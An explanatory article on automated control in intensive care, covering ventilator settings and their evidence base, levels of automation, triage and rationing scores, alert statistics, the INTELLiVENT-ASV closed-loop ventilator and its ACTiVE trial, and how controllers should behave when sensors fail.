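# How AI systems should act when they control ventilators, triage and scarce hospital resources

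## What hospital software controls and how its performance is measured

Hospital software now influences decisions about life support. A ventilator can increase the oxygen it delivers when a patient's blood oxygen falls. Other programs read patient records and warn staff when someone is getting worse, and emergency departments use scoring tools to decide the order in which they see patients. Some emergency plans would use a score to choose who gets a ventilator if there are too few. People disagree about how much of this a machine should do by itself, and the answer probably differs between making a small change in oxygen and assigning the last free ventilator.

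### What a ventilator does

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough alone. The air goes in through a tube in the windpipe or through a tight mask. In control modes the machine does all the work of breathing, usually for patients under heavy sedation. In support modes the patient starts each breath and the machine adds to it.

Staff choose the ventilator's settings, including tidal volume and breathing rate. *Biomedical engineer's guide to the clinical aspects of intensive care mechanical ventilation* (Major, Chiew and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual values. Tidal volume is the amount of air in one breath. Clinicians scale it to predicted body weight, which they calculate from height and sex, because lungs do not grow when a person gains weight. For acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe failure of inflamed, fluid-filled lungs,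 the recommended range is 4 to 8 milliliters per kilogram. Breathing rate is commonly 16 to 20 breaths a minute.

Minute ventilation is the volume of each breath multiplied by the number of breaths per minute, and it largely determines how fast the body clears carbon dioxide. The usual goal for an adult is 8 to 10 liters per minute. A patient with a predicted weight of 70 kilograms who gets 6 milliliters per kilogram receives 420 milliliters per breath, so 20 breaths a minute deliver 8.4 liters. If a doctor or a program cuts the breath to 5 milliliters per kilogram, the rate has to rise to 24 breaths a minute to move the same amount of air.

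The other two settings mainly affect how much oxygen reaches the blood. The oxygen fraction is the share of oxygen in the gas, from 21% in ordinary air up to 100%. Positive end-expiratory pressure, or PEEP, is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the airways at the end of each breath out, to hold open parts of the lung that might otherwise collapse. Clinicians most often set PEEP from a table that pairs it with the oxygen fraction. They monitor the result with a pulse oximeter, a sensor that shines light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's hemoglobin that carries oxygen.

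### How too much or too little support does harm

Too little support deprives the organs of oxygen and lets carbon dioxide build up. Skrifvars and Aneman note in *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study* (2025) that a saturation below 90% is a common threshold for low blood oxygen. The threshold is used because the blood's oxygen content drops steeply below about that point.

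The harm from too much support took longer to establish. Doctors traditionally gave breaths of 10 to 15 milliliters per kilogram. In *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000), investigators randomly assigned patients with acute lung injury or ARDS to start at either 12 or 6 milliliters per kilogram. They stopped the trial after 861 patients because 39.8% of the patients on large breaths had died, compared with 31.0% of those on small ones. The small-breath group also averaged 12 ventilator-free days (days alive and off the ventilator out of the first 28), compared with 10 in the large-breath group. The two groups also had different pressure limits, so the trial did not test breath size alone.

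Small breaths can also injure the lung. If it empties too far, parts of it collapse and then snap open with the next breath, which damages the tissue around them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ventilator-induced lung injury*, cite an estimate that reopening a collapsed region with a pressure of 30 centimeters of water exposes the neighboring tissue to a shear stress of 140 centimeters of water. They also describe an old experiment in which high airway pressure without PEEP flooded rats' lungs with fluid, while the same airway pressure with 10 centimeters of PEEP did not. But PEEP can overstretch the lung too, and Major and colleagues report no consensus on the best level, which differs between patients and changes over time in the same patient.

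Patients can also injure their own lungs by breathing in hard, which lowers the pressure around the lungs and stretches them further than the ventilator's push alone would. Li and colleagues cite animal experiments in which this injury occurred even though tidal volume and airway pressure were strictly controlled. A controller that reads only those two numbers would not detect the problem. Sedatives and muscle-blocking drugs stop the effort, but if it stops completely, the breathing muscles waste and the patient may need the ventilator for longer.

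Oxygen follows the same pattern at the extremes. *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, a review of oxygen trials, describes a trial in which 442 patients with septic shock got either 100% oxygen for a day or just enough to reach a blood oxygen saturation of 88 to 95%. The investigators stopped the trial early for safety reasons. More patients died on pure oxygen, though that difference could have been due to chance. Serious complications were also more frequent in that group.

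The evidence shows much less difference between moderate oxygen targets. Martin, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients*, randomized 16,500 ventilated patients in 97 British intensive care units to a saturation target of 90% or to whatever their doctors preferred. Typical saturations were 93.3% in the first group and 95.1% in the second. After 90 days, 35.4% of the first group and 34.9% of the second had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. The best target may still depend on the illness. A meta-analysis, *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)*, suggests that lower targets may help in sepsis and after cardiac arrest and calls for caution in ARDS. Martin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the target's effect between the diagnostic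 groups in their trial.

### Levels of automation, from display to acting alone

Suppose a patient's target saturation is 90 to 96% and the reading falls to 87%. Software can do more or less about it.

| Level of automation | What the software does | If nobody responds for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows the reading and sounds an alarm | Oxygen stays where it was |
| Recommend | Proposes a higher setting for a nurse to dial in | Oxygen stays where it was |
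| Act after approval | Prepares the change and makes it when a nurse presses "accept" | Oxygen stays where it was |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces the change and makes it after 30 seconds unless a nurse cancels | Oxygen rises after 30 seconds |
| Act alone | Raises the oxygen at once and keeps adjusting it | Oxygen rises, then falls again as the patient recovers |

When a ward is busy, software that needs approval to change a treatment can leave a patient short of oxygen while it waits. If it can act unless someone vetoes the change, a false reading from a loose sensor can alter the treatment before anyone has looked. Approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a nurse who has pressed "accept" two hundred times may press it again without checking (automation bias).

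The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers closed-loop devices, which measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically using a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator such as a gas blender or a pump. The guidance ties the level of automation to how much the user is involved in a particular decision. One device can therefore have several levels of automation at once, so a description of its autonomy needs to specify the decision. For example, a ventilator may adjust the oxygen fraction by itself, second by second, while a doctor alone chooses the target oxygen saturation.

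Researchers have tested both ends of this range on patients. *Feasibility and reliability of an automated controller of inspired oxygen concentration* (Saihi, Richard and colleagues, 2014) studied 20 ventilated patients with a system that compared their oxygen saturation with a target of 92 to 96% and proposed oxygen settings in real time. A research nurse applied the settings, so the system only made recommendations.

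A larger American trial, SAVE-O2 AI, tested a device that adjusts patients' oxygen automatically, with results released in August 2026. The 300 patients were breathing extra oxygen at 1 to 10 liters a minute and were not on ventilators. Kelley (2026), in *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients*, reported that patients on the device spent 85% of the time in the target range, compared with 63% for patients whose oxygen staff adjusted by hand. The FDA had not cleared the device for sale in the United States.

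In the slides from the investigators' presentation, Douin's *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults*, time with oxygen saturation above the target range fell from 29% to 9%, and time below 88% fell from 3.6% to 2.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing surplus oxygen, but there is little evidence that a modest surplus harms patients. Martin and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 13 trials in 10,632 adults that found no significant difference in deaths between sparing and generous oxygen. The reduction in low readings is smaller but probably matters more. Four patients died in the automatic group and five in the other, too few to tell whether the device affects survival.

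The better argument for automation may be that the job is hard for people. In the British trial, staff had to keep adjusting the oxygen to hold the lower target. Among the patients whose hourly records the investigators followed, 42% had at least one period when staff did not do this. Staffing problems and lack of awareness accounted for 857 of the 2,271 lapses that lasted three hours or more, and other clinical priorities accounted for another 413. An automated system would not be called away to another patient, but it would hold a badly chosen target as consistently as a good one.

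### Two kinds of triage

Triage means sorting patients, and the word covers two different jobs. In an ordinary emergency department, it decides who is seen first. Many nurses use the Emergency Severity Index. As the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index (ESI)* explains, it has five levels, with the most urgent cases in level 1 and the least urgent in level 5. The nurse judges urgency and, for less urgent patients, also predicts how many resources, such as tests or treatments, they will need. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook*, two university teaching hospitals first used the index in 1999. The typical dangerous error is under-triage, which gives a patient a lower urgency than their condition warrants. That patient waits too long and may die as a result, but the department still intends to treat everyone in the queue, and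 a nurse who notices the patient getting worse can move them up.

In extreme scarcity, triage determines which patients go without care. *Operationalizing Crisis Standards of Care* (Walsh and Chakravarti, 2021) describes how hospitals move from conventional care to contingency measures and then to crisis standards of care, the rules for rationing when there is too little for everyone. At that point the aim changes from meeting each patient's needs to doing the most good for the most people, which in practice means favoring patients who are likely to survive.

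A rationing rule can reverse the order of the emergency queue, which puts very ill patients first. It may move them to the back because it treats a high severity score as a sign that a ventilator would not save them. A program that predicts death accurately could be used for either ranking, and its accuracy does not determine which one is appropriate. Errors in rationing are also harder to correct, since a patient who does not get a ventilator may have no later chance to be reassessed.

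### Measuring an alert on 1,000 patients

Time in range can measure how well an oxygen controller performs, but alerts and risk scores need other measures. In a hypothetical ward population of 1,000 patients, 20 are developing a dangerous infection. The software flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 patients without the infection, a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert identifies. The alert identified 18 of 20, so its sensitivity is 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The software raised 116 flags, of which 18 were correct, so the value is under 16% and a nurse who answers every alarm will find the condition less than one time in six.

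The test itself is decent. The trouble is arithmetic: there are 49 patients without the infection for every one who has it, so even a small error rate among them swamps the true cases. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition. Move the same software to a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients have the infection and it produces 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 69%. Nobody has improved the software. For the same reason, a figure from one hospital may not hold in another.

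Staff can reduce false alarms by making the alert harder to trigger, but it then misses more infections. If a stricter threshold cuts the false alarms on the original ward from 98 to 10 but catches only 12 of the 20 infections, more than half of the alarms are now correct, but eight sick patients get no warning instead of two. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed infection does and what else nurses would do with the time they spend on false alarms, neither of which these statistics measure.

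AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the software ranks patients across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the infection has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. The ward's 20 patients with the infection and 980 without it form 19,600 such pairs. If the software gives only "flag" or "no flag", it ranks 15,876 pairs correctly, ties on 3,528 and gets 196 backwards, which makes an AUROC of 0.90. A coin toss would score 0.5, and Walsh and Chakravarti call anything above 0.8 excellent. Because AUROC takes no account of how rare the condition is, the software can have an "excellent" score even though 84% of its alarms are wrong.

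AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates that occur. Suppose the software shows an average infection risk of 40% for the 116 patients it flags. That implies about 46 infections, but only 18 occur. Dividing every predicted risk on the ward by the same number would lower the expected total without changing the order of the patients, so AUROC would stay the same. Poor calibration may not matter much for an emergency queue, where only the order counts. It does matter for a rationing rule that refuses a ventilator to anyone whose predicted risk of death exceeds a fixed limit. If the predicted risks were twice too high, the rule would turn away people whose true risk was well below the limit.

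## How a ventilator adjusts itself to the patient

INTELLiVENT-ASV, a ventilator mode from the Swiss manufacturer Hamilton Medical, applies closed-loop control to nearly every setting described above: the volume of air, the breathing rate, the oxygen fraction and PEEP. It can run from shortly after a doctor places the breathing tube until the tube comes out. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, and Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024) lists most of them, so anyone can look up how the mode will respond to a given reading. This is harder with controllers that learn their settings from patient records.

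### What staff set first

A nurse or doctor enters the patient's sex and height, and the ventilator calculates predicted body weight from them. This step is easy to get wrong. If staff restart the machine from standby with "Last patient" selected, it keeps the previous height, sex and settings.

Next, staff select ARDS, brain injury or chronic hypercapnia (long-standing high carbon dioxide, usually from chronic bronchitis or emphysema) if the patient has one of these conditions. If they select nothing, the ventilator starts at 60% oxygen and a PEEP of 5 centimeters of water. For ARDS, it starts at 100% oxygen and a PEEP of 8, and it moves 20% more air. The brain injury setting strictly controls carbon dioxide to protect against high pressure inside the skull. According to the manual, carbon dioxide and skull pressure may both rise if staff forget to select this setting for a patient who needs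 it.

The condition also determines the target ranges. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an online appraisal of a large trial of this mode, lists a target oxygen saturation of 92 to 96% for most patients, 88 to 94% in ARDS and 95 to 99% after brain injury. Staff can adjust these ranges. For a patient with no special condition, they can lower the saturation range by up to 5 percentage points or raise it by up to 4. They also set upper and lower limits for PEEP and choose whether the machine or a person controls each of minute ventilation, PEEP and oxygen, except that a person always controls PEEP after a brain injury.

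### Carbon dioxide and the amount of air

A sensor in the breathing circuit measures the carbon dioxide at the end of each breath out. The reading is normally 2 to 5 millimeters of mercury below the level in arterial blood, which is close enough for the ventilator to use as a guide. In diseased lungs the gap widens, and the ventilator can't measure the blood level, so staff have to take a blood sample and correct for the difference. In one of the manual's examples, the sensor reads 45, the blood level is 55 and the doctor wants a blood level of 45. The doctor lowers the target by 10, and the ventilator then works toward a sensor reading of 35.

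For a patient who makes no effort to breathe, the ventilator increases minute ventilation when carbon dioxide is above the target range and reduces it when carbon dioxide is below that range. Minute ventilation can go from 70% to 200% of normal for the patient's size.

Once the patient starts five breaths in a row, the ventilator switches to adjusting minute ventilation according to the patient's breathing rate, because fast breathing can be a sign of tiring. It does this only if carbon dioxide is not too high and staff have not selected brain injury. If the ventilator's own target is 14 breaths a minute at 100% minute ventilation, it accepts 16 to 24 breaths a minute. Above 24 it increases minute ventilation, and below 16 it reduces it. If carbon dioxide rises more than 3 millimeters of mercury above the upper limit, the ventilator goes back to controlling carbon dioxide directly.

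Breathing rate is a poor measure of effort, so a patient who breathes slowly but hard enough to injure their lungs could stay within the accepted range.

### Choosing the breathing rate

To choose between many small breaths and a few large ones, Hamilton's engineers borrowed from physiology. In 1950 Arthur Otis and colleagues studied unassisted breathing on the assumption that the brain picks the rate that takes the least work. van der Staay and Chatburn (2018), in *Advanced modes of mechanical ventilation and optimal targeting schemes*, set out the mathematics. Leaving out turbulence, the work per minute is

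power = V² ÷ (2 × C × f) + π² × R × V² ÷ 4.

Here f is the breathing rate and V is the total minute ventilation. C is compliance, the volume the lungs take in per unit of pressure, and R is the resistance of the airways. The first term is the work of stretching the lungs, which is large when breaths are few and deep. The second is the work of pushing air through the airways.

The total V also depends on the rate, because part of every breath fills only the windpipe and other airways, where no gas exchange happens. This part is the dead space, V_D. What has to stay constant is the alveolar ventilation, V_A, the air per minute that reaches the parts of the lung where gas exchange does happen, so V = V_A + f × V_D. Rapid breathing wastes more air. The rate with the least work is where the slope of the power curve is zero:

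f = (−1 + √(1 + 4π² × RC × V_A ÷ V_D)) ÷ (2π² × RC).

This is usually called the Otis equation, although Jere Mead later simplified it to this form. RC, the time constant, is resistance times compliance. It measures how quickly the lungs empty. A relaxed patient breathes out about 63% of a breath in one time constant.

Take a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kilograms and a total ventilation of 7 liters per minute. At the normal 2.2 milliliters per kilogram, the dead space is 154 milliliters, or 0.154 liters. The time constant is 0.6 seconds, which has to go in as 0.01 minutes because the rate is per minute. The 7 liters also include the wasted air, so V_A is 7 − 0.154f and the unknown rate appears on both sides. Substituting and rearranging gives

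π² × RC × f² + 2f = V ÷ V_D, or 0.0987f² + 2f = 45.45.

The result is 13.6 breaths a minute, each of about 515 milliliters (7.4 milliliters per kilogram). Entering 7 liters as V_A by mistake gives 17 breaths a minute instead.

The ventilator measures the time constant from the patient's exhalations, so the breathing rate and volume it chooses change with the condition of the lungs. *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* (Arnal, Garnero and colleagues, 2013) reported median time constants of 0.47 seconds in ARDS and 1.22 seconds in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), among patients who were not breathing for themselves. With the other numbers unchanged, the equation gives 14.5 breaths a minute of 481 milliliters each for ARDS and 10.9 breaths a minute of 644 milliliters each for COPD. The rate is lower for COPD because obstructed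 lungs take longer to empty than the stiff lungs of ARDS.

But the breathing pattern that takes the least work for a person breathing unaided is not necessarily the least harmful one for a lung that a machine inflates. In *Adaptive support ventilation modes*, an article on Hamilton's website, Karjaghli and Saihi (2023) cite a study of ten patients with acute lung injury. When doctors switched the patients to an earlier mode that relied on the Otis equation, the average breath grew from 6.5 to 9.0 milliliters per kilogram. Limiting the pressure made the breaths smaller again, but the patients then got too little air in total, and staff had to return them to their original mode.

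Hamilton changed the algorithm in 2017. It added a second equation from Mead, which finds the rate that needs the least average force per breath:

f = (V_A ÷ V_D)^(1/3) × (2π × RC)^(−2/3).

For the 70-kilogram patient, this equation alone gives 18.9 breaths a minute of 371 milliliters each, or 5.3 milliliters per kilogram. The current version accounts for both work and force, so its setting probably falls between the two answers. The figure of 13.6 therefore solves the Otis equation but does not predict what a new ventilator would do.

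Staff still need to check the volume limit. If they select no condition, the alarm sounds by default at 10 milliliters per kilogram. According to the manual, the software's own limit is 1.5 times the alarm setting, or 15 milliliters per kilogram at the default. That is larger than the large breaths linked to more deaths in the 2000 trial. A separate pressure limit will often stop a breath from getting that big, but staff who want a strict volume limit have to lower the alarm setting.

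### Oxygen and pressure

The oxygen controller raises the oxygen fraction quickly and lowers it slowly. When saturation is below target, it raises the fraction by a tenth of its current value every 30 seconds. When saturation is too high, it lowers the fraction by a twentieth every 60 seconds. A patient on 40% oxygen whose saturation drops would be on about 53% after three increases, and getting back to 40% would take about six minutes. If saturation falls into an emergency zone, the ventilator goes straight to 100% oxygen and sounds an alarm.

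The controller changes PEEP more slowly, by 1 centimeter of water every six minutes in either direction. When increasing support, it follows a curve that pairs PEEP with the oxygen fraction, much like the tables clinicians use. When reducing support, it lowers oxygen first and then PEEP, to keep the lung open. By default it keeps PEEP between 5 and 15.

All of this depends on the pulse oximeter. After 30 seconds without a reliable signal, the ventilator freezes its oxygen and PEEP controls and sounds an alarm. The emergency increase also stops working.

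### Weaning, and who removes the tube

Weaning means reducing support until the patient can breathe alone. The ventilator does this only if staff turn on a function called Quick Wean, and the manual requires them to assess the patient first. Quick Wean raises the carbon dioxide target by up to 5 millimeters of mercury, which encourages the patient to breathe. If the patient is breathing without strain, the function then lowers minute ventilation toward 70% in steps of no more than 1% per breath.

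Staff can also allow automatic breathing trials, which test how the patient copes with very little help. By default, the ventilator starts a trial only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and only after several readings, including oxygen, PEEP and breathing rate, have stayed within set limits. During the trial, it cuts minute ventilation to 25%. If a reading stays outside its limits for too long, the ventilator ends the trial and restores the earlier support.

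The ventilator does not control when the breathing tube is removed. Hamilton Medical states that responsibility for final decisions on weaning and extubation (removing the tube) "rests solely with the physician/operator". The reasons are practical as well as legal. *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022), the protocol for the ACTiVE trial, required patients to be awake and cooperative, with an adequate cough and stable blood pressure, before extubation. The ventilator's controllers use none of these criteria, even though a patient who passes a breathing trial may still be unable to clear their own airway.

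Staff may also need to take back other controls. Arnal and colleagues followed 100 patients in a French intensive care unit for a total of 392 days on an early version of the software. It ran fully automatically 95% of the time, and they reported no safety problems. Staff turned off automatic control of oxygen and PEEP for a day in seven patients, five of them in shock, because the oximeter signal was poor. In two others, the gap between the carbon dioxide reading and the level in the blood grew so wide that the blood became severely acidic, and staff took over the ventilation. The study had no comparison group. Hamilton paid the hospital's research unit €8,000 toward the study, and one of the investigators later took a part-time job at the company.

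### The ACTiVE trial

A much larger trial, *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (Sinnige et al., 2026), compared INTELLiVENT-ASV with ventilation that staff adjusted by hand. Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults within an hour of starting ventilation, if doctors expected them to need it for at least a day. Both groups followed standard rules for sedation and weaning. ZonMw, a Dutch public research funder, paid for the trial. Botta and colleagues report that Hamilton had no role in its design, though the protocol lists Hamilton's research department among its author affiliations.

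Because treatment had to start quickly, the investigators randomized patients first and asked them or their relatives for written consent within 72 hours. They randomized 1,514 people but had to exclude 313, about a fifth of each group, for lack of consent. That left 1,201 to analyze, 602 on automated ventilation and 599 on conventional ventilation.

The main outcome was ventilator-free days in the first 28 days. The median was 16.7 with automation and 16.3 without, a difference that chance could easily explain (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). The Bottom Line, drawing on the full paper, reports that 37.2% of the automated group and 36.5% of the conventional group had died by day 28. It also reports that survivors in the automated group spent slightly longer on the ventilator (3.3 days versus 2.6), although that could also be chance.

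Other results favored the machine:

| Result | Automated | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| In the "critical" range of ventilation | 26.9% | 45.0% |
| Severe low blood oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mostly turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The favorable result in the first row comes from only 13% of the patients, because the investigators needed breath-by-breath recordings that most patients did not have. They graded ventilation as optimal, acceptable or critical by tidal volume, airway pressure, carbon dioxide and oxygen saturation. The software holds two of those four measures to a target, so a good grade mainly shows that it meets its own targets.

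The differences in low oxygen and rescue treatment were no longer statistically significant after the investigators corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The correction matters because testing 20 outcomes in two groups that do not really differ will, on average, produce one that looks significant at the usual 5% level. Staff also knew which patients were on automation, which could have affected when they turned someone face down. A machine that reacts within 30 seconds could plausibly reduce episodes of low oxygen, but this trial does not establish that it does.

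### What "no difference" means

ACTiVE was a superiority trial, which tests whether one treatment is better than another. The investigators planned for about 1,200 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.5 ventilator-free days. But results varied more between patients than expected, so the actual chance was probably lower, and the trial could have missed a small benefit.

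A superiority trial that finds no difference does not show that the treatments are equally safe. To show that automation is no worse, investigators must decide in advance how much extra harm they would accept, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The ACTiVE protocol set no such limit. The trial's estimate for the risk of death ranged from 14% lower with automation to 25% higher. In a group where 36.5% would otherwise die, that is very roughly four fewer deaths per 100 patients to seven more. The Bottom Line concludes that the trial "establishes safety", which seems too strong. The result makes a very large increase in deaths seem unlikely, and nothing in it suggests that the software was dangerous in these units.

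The control group got unusually good care. Staff were supposed to keep these patients' breaths at 6 to 8 milliliters per kilogram and check at least three times a day whether they were ready to do more of the breathing. Even before randomization, the average breath in both groups was about 6.5 milliliters per kilogram, so automation had little to correct. It might help more in a hospital with fewer or less experienced staff, but it might also do worse there, since someone still has to choose the targets and notice a bad sensor reading.

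The trial also left out people whose breathing is harder to manage, including those with a body mass index above 40, restrictive lung disease or certain nerve and muscle diseases. It excluded anyone whose pulse oximeter was known to be unreliable, for example because of carbon monoxide poisoning, so ACTiVE cannot show how the software would perform with any of these patients. Of the patients it did include, only about a third were on a ventilator because of respiratory failure. Many of the rest had had a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem, and their ventilators may have needed less adjustment.

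Earlier trials had been more encouraging. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) pooled 62 trials with 5,052 participants and found that automated systems probably cut time on the ventilator by 24%, with little or no effect on deaths. The review searched for trials in February 2024, so it does not include ACTiVE. The trials averaged about 80 people each and covered 11 systems, and the size of the effect varied considerably between them. Some compared automation with ordinary care that followed no weaning protocol. Much of the benefit may come from checking regularly whether a patient can breathe with less help, which ACTiVE's control group already had. No one has tested this directly, but it fits both sets of results. If so, a hospital without a good weaning routine could get some of the same benefit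 by adopting one, with or without new ventilators.

### Less work for staff

Automation could still be worthwhile if it gave the same results with less work. Botta and colleagues point out that intensive care staff adjust a ventilator at most once an hour, and that hospitals expect more patients and fewer nurses.

An earlier randomized trial measured workload over the first 48 hours in 80 patients. Staff made fewer manual changes with INTELLiVENT-ASV than with conventional modes, although the total number of changes, including the ventilator's own, was higher. Oxygen saturation and tidal volume were in the optimal range more often with INTELLiVENT-ASV, but the highest airway pressure was outside its optimal range more often.

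The trial measured workload by counting manual changes, which are only part of a nurse's job. With automation, a nurse makes fewer of them but still has to check the sensors, compare their readings with blood samples and reset the targets when the patient's condition changes. If a hospital gives each nurse more patients because of the software, the nurse will have less time for these tasks. Neither this trial nor ACTiVE tested what happens then.

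## What happens when a sensor, device or network fails

When INTELLiVENT-ASV loses the signal from its pulse oximeter, it freezes the oxygen and PEEP settings and sounds an alarm. Its engineers could instead have made the ventilator return to an oxygen level that a nurse chose earlier, go to 100%, or shut down. The best response depends on the patient, and sensors fail often enough for the choice to matter. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes an early controller for a drug that raises blood pressure. Monitoring failures interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the blood pressure readings.

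### The safeguards around a controller

The FDA's nonbinding guidance on closed-loop devices recommends several safeguards around the control algorithm. It relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard covers every kind of controller, including neural networks, and a manufacturer that claims to comply must meet all its requirements (IEC, 2020).

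Entry criteria keep automatic treatment from starting until the device has enough information about the patient. A ventilator, for example, might need the patient's height, a diagnosis and a reliable oxygen reading. Exit criteria cover what staff need to know when automatic treatment ends.

Other safeguards can limit the treatment itself by setting a minimum and maximum dose, a maximum rate of change and a cap on the total dose over time. The total should include any drug the patient has received but not yet responded to. Felippe and colleagues report that a change in the infusion rate of norepinephrine, a common blood pressure drug, takes three to five minutes to work. A controller that raised the dose every minute would make three to five increases before the first one took effect, and the patient's blood pressure could then rise far too high.

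The software also has to recognize bad readings. It can reject values that are impossible or that change faster than a body can, and many sensors report the quality of their own signal. When readings stop altogether, software that keeps using the last one can harm the patient. Suppose the last oxygen saturation reading was 97%, just above target, and the controller lowers the oxygen setting by a twentieth of its current level every minute. It would take the patient from 40% oxygen to ordinary air in about 13 minutes. Freezing the oxygen setting when readings stop avoids this.

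A more sophisticated algorithm doesn't make up for a poor sensor. Felippe and colleagues describe a blood pressure controller whose developers added a feature that responded to how fast the pressure rose or fell. The typical error grew from 9.5% to 13.1% of the target, probably because the new feature reacted to noise in the readings.

To help investigators after a failure, the IEC requires the device to be able to log the target, the controller's output, the measured reading and any other patient measurement the controller uses. The FDA suggests also logging mode changes, staff interventions and everything staff enter on the screen. Without these additions, investigators might see that the oxygen rose at 3 a.m. but not know whether a nurse or the software raised it.

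### One fault, step by step

In this hypothetical case, a sedated patient is on a ventilator that adjusts oxygen automatically. The target saturation is 92 to 96%.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | A nurse turns the patient and leaves. The oximeter slips off the patient's finger. The last reading was 94%, on 45% oxygen. |
| 0:02 | The ventilator detects the missing signal, stops adjusting oxygen and holds it at 45%. It continues to deliver breaths. |
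| 0:05 | An alarm sounds. The screen reads "Oxygen sensor disconnected. Automatic oxygen control off. Holding 45%." |
| 2:00 | The nurse returns. The screen shows that saturation stayed at 94% over the past hour while oxygen rose from 35% to 45%. |
| 2:20 | The nurse raises oxygen to 50% as a precaution and puts the sensor on the other hand. |
| 3:00 | The signal is steady. The nurse confirms that automatic control can resume, starting from 50%. |

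Real devices follow parts of this sequence. According to its manual, the Breas Vivo 2 ventilator raises an alarm after two seconds without an oximeter signal and continues treatment at the current settings. The prototype that Saihi and colleagues tested kept the last oxygen setting whenever signal quality fell below a fixed threshold.

The nurse needs to see the hour of history to take over properly. If the screen showed only "sensor disconnected" and a setting of 45%, the nurse would have no reason to suspect that the patient was getting worse. The FDA recommends that the screen also explain why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. If staff gave treatment by hand while automatic control was off, the device should prompt them to enter it before automatic control resumes. This matters most with drugs, since a pump that has no record of a manual dose could repeat it.

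Some controllers can also give too much treatment after they resume. They add up past errors and increase treatment as the total grows, which helps to correct a small but persistent shortfall. If treatment is already at its maximum, the total keeps growing and can hold the dose too high for some time after the patient recovers. Engineers call this integral windup. They can prevent it by freezing the total when treatment reaches a limit or the signal disappears.

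### Why switching off is not safe, and what to do instead

A ventilator can't stop when a sensor fails, as a factory robot usually can, because a heavily sedated patient may not breathe without it. In *SOLVe*, a study of an experimental ventilation controller, investigators disconnected the ventilator for 15 seconds at a time. After one disconnection, oxygen saturation fell as low as 85.6% and was below target for 100 seconds.

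The ventilator therefore has to keep delivering breaths in its fallback mode, but engineers must also decide how much oxygen those breaths should contain. *Pulse oximetry signal loss during hypoxic episodes in preterm infants* (Langanky, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) studied a controller that switched to a back-up oxygen level whenever it lost the signal. This level followed the infant's recent average, so it usually reflected what the infant needed when well.

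Recordings of 24 preterm infants showed 76 episodes in which oxygen saturation stayed below 80% for at least 30 seconds. The signal dropped out during 50 of these. Median saturation was 82% both when the signal disappeared and when it returned, so the infants were probably still short of oxygen while the controller gave them the lower, back-up amount. Of 102 signal losses, 90 ended with saturation below target and only one with it above.

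The infants spent a median of 62 seconds below 80% saturation in episodes with signal loss and 43 seconds in the others. The cut in oxygen may have prolonged the episodes, but a longer episode also gives the signal more time to drop out. Langanky and colleagues suggest keeping oxygen at its raised level while the signal is lost, or even increasing it slightly. They cite an earlier study, in which staff adjusted the infants' oxygen by hand, that advised against changing oxygen without a reading. Median saturation in that study was about 3 percentage points higher when the signal returned.

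The signal was lost for about 40% of the time in the affected episodes, when the infants most needed the sensor, compared with 1 to 5% of the recordings as a whole. Adults may have the same problem. In the French study of INTELLiVENT-ASV, most of the patients with a poor oximeter signal were in shock. A sensible rule might be to hold the last setting if the patient was stable when the signal disappeared, and never to reduce oxygen if saturation was low or falling at that point.

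Back-up settings can also go out of date. According to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, all existing automatic insulin systems return to a preset rate when they fail. If that rate is wrong for the patient, blood sugar can stay too high or too low. A hospital that uses preset values for oxygen or drugs has to review them as each patient's condition changes.

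### How long staff have to respond

A held setting is only safe for so long. For a fallback mode that relies on staff, designers need

time to detect the fault + time to reach the patient + time to understand and act < time until harm.

Suppose a patient would come to harm four minutes after a fault. If the device takes 30 seconds to detect the fault and a nurse takes two minutes to arrive, the nurse has 90 seconds to diagnose and fix it. If the nurse takes three minutes on a busy night, only 30 seconds remain. These delays are realistic, as Felippe and colleagues report that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond when blood pressure drops. If detection, arrival and repair could together take more than four minutes, the device needs a fallback that keeps the patient safe for longer, such as a second sensor.

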